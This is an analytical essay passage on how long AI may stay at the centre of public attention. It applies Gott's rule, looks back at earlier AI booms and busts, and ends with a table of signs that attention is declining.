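Gott's rule assumes that the observer arrives at a random time. He would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. Asking how long AI will dominate raises a similar problem, because people are more likely to ask when a subject seems to be everywhere, near its peak. That could mean less time is left than the rule allows. The advertising used to measure the internet boom rose for about two years, then fell to half its peak within a year.

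Gott's interval also depends on the starting date. "AI" first passed 1 per cent of Hacker News titles in October 2016, during the excitement over deep learning. If we count from then, ten years have passed and the interval becomes roughly 3 to 30 more years. The later date is better for measuring dominance, since 1 per cent of titles is not dominance, but Gott's rule gives no basis for choosing between the dates.

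### The supply of AI news

A subject stays near its peak only while new events keep replacing old ones, so the news of 2025 and 2026 may be a better guide than any average from past technologies. Caves similarly argues that current information about a particular case is usually more useful than general expectations about how long such things last.

The events of those two years included DeepSeek's sudden fame, Anthropic's sale of shares to the public and an AI proof that topped Hacker News. In 2023, AI news came largely from a few companies' products. It now also comes from mathematics, the stock market and employers, and these sources are less likely to all stop producing news at the same time.

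Share prices are a new source of attention to AI. Interest in Bitcoin has returned after each large move in its price, and AI companies that sell shares to the public will also give people prices to check. Both rises and falls would draw attention.

Most of these events still depend on investors' money, however. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the attention AI gets comes from events investors pay for, and that those events stopped tomorrow. If stories about them faded as quickly as in a typical media storm, attention to AI would fall to about half its present level within two months. Research results, lawsuits and disputes over jobs would supply the rest for some time.

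Gartner (2026) estimates that if AI providers keep spending at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that its owners might have to record it as worth less than they paid. To cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12 per cent return, the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by then, an average of $1.7 trillion a year from 2026 to 2030. The exposed infrastructure would not necessarily lose its value, but the sum is large enough that a revenue shortfall could end much of the promotion that keeps AI in the news.

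### Is AI an exception?

Many people expect AI to hold attention longer than earlier technologies because it keeps gaining abilities, and this is the best argument for a long period of dominance. Apps in 2013 did much the same things as apps in 2010, while each generation of AI models has been able to do things the last couldn't, and every new ability gives reporters something to cover. The argument fails if people stop noticing the improvements. A model that does a specialist's work better may matter more than ChatGPT did and still interest fewer readers.

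More than a billion people use AI, but heavy use does not guarantee lasting public attention, since the internet and apps both gained users while they were losing attention. Heavy use does protect a technology from collapse, so AI's dominance is likely to end with AI being absorbed into everyday life, but the number of users is little help in predicting when.

AI could stay prominent, as the economy always does, if its effects on jobs and politics reach most people and not just a minority, as the problems Downs described did. So far Americans don't name AI among the country's main problems. Even if they start to, articles about layoffs and wages may mention AI only briefly while coverage of AI itself shrinks.

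#### Earlier AI booms

People have also said "this time is different" about AI before. AI caused great excitement in the 1960s, as did an early chatbot called ELIZA. Funding and interest fell in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued in a 1969 book that the neural networks of the day would never solve practical problems. A second boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Collecting and encoding the specialists' knowledge proved too hard, and another slump followed. According to The Economist, research interest in AI was declining as late as 2020.

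To date these swings, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen gathered 16 published diagrams of AI's history, scored each from +10 at its highest point to −10 at its lowest, and combined them. The diagrams show 1995 to 2010 as one long slump. But researchers spent the second half of that period working intensively on the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by software that could reason about them, and the field's own classification system puts that work outside AI. Some of the slump may therefore reflect how the work was classified. Because every diagram's peak scores +10, the results also can't show how large the 1980s boom was compared with today's.

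Software agents had an earlier boom in the 1990s that sounds much like the present one. In 1996 the researcher Hyacinth Nwana wrote that an information-based company that did not invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". In 1999 Nwana and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high. In the present boom, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted in December 2024 that agents would take over the logic inside business software.

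Pitkäranta and Hyvönen are cautious about this, since neural networks also went through several disappointments before their breakthrough in the 2010s. The earlier slumps are good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about AI's near future, but weaker evidence about public attention, because it was mostly researchers and funders who lost interest. The general public had little to lose interest in, since it had no AI product that it used every day.

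#### Forecasts with names attached

The economics commentator Noah Smith, quoted by The Economist in 2024, expected AI to follow the path of every other technology, with a "giant expensive build-out of infrastructure", then "a huge bust", then a slow revival as people worked out how to use it. Railways in nineteenth-century Britain and the internet both fit that account. Smith gave no dates, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong. The Economist was more sceptical about the revival and thought "easy come, easy go" a better summary of technology's history. More than two years later, attention to AI has risen a long way, and the figures show neither a bust nor a decline.

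If Smith's forecast is right, the bust would be major news for some months. Advertising, launches and newsletters would then decline, as they did in 2001. The revival would bring back little attention, because it would consist of companies quietly learning to use what they had bought.

### Signs that attention is falling

Several measures could show that AI's dominance is ending, and some could also show whether it is ending by collapse or by absorption.

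| What to watch | What a decline would look like | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and articles in the week after a major launch | Smaller for each of several launches in a row | People no longer notice the difference between models |
| Venture funding and advertising by AI companies | Lower for two or three quarters running | Collapse, because there is less money for promotion |
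| Company names and product descriptions | Firms take "AI" out | The label has lost its value |
| Hacker News titles containing "AI" | Below about 8 per cent a month, half of February 2026's share | Loss of the most interested readers |
| Articles mainly about AI, and articles that only mention it | The former fall while the latter rise | Absorption |
| S&P 500 calls mentioning AI | Below about 170, half the record | A late stage of either |

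Reactions to AI launches should weaken first, since audiences can lose interest while companies are still spending freely. The number of earnings calls that mention AI should fall last, because a single mention is enough for a call to count. The number of mentions per call would show a decline sooner.

Other apparent signs of fading attention are easy to misread. FactSet's count has dipped twice since 2023 and reached a new high after each dip. Neither the fall in share prices in the summer of 2024 nor generative AI's move into Gartner's "trough of disillusionment" reduced attention.

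A war or a pandemic could also push AI's share of attention below half its peak without ending its dominance. After Covid took over the news, Swiss climate campaigners needed about seven months to win back substantial coverage. Half a year is therefore too short to judge whether AI's dominance has ended after a shock of that size, and a researcher would have to check whether AI's share recovered once the crisis faded.
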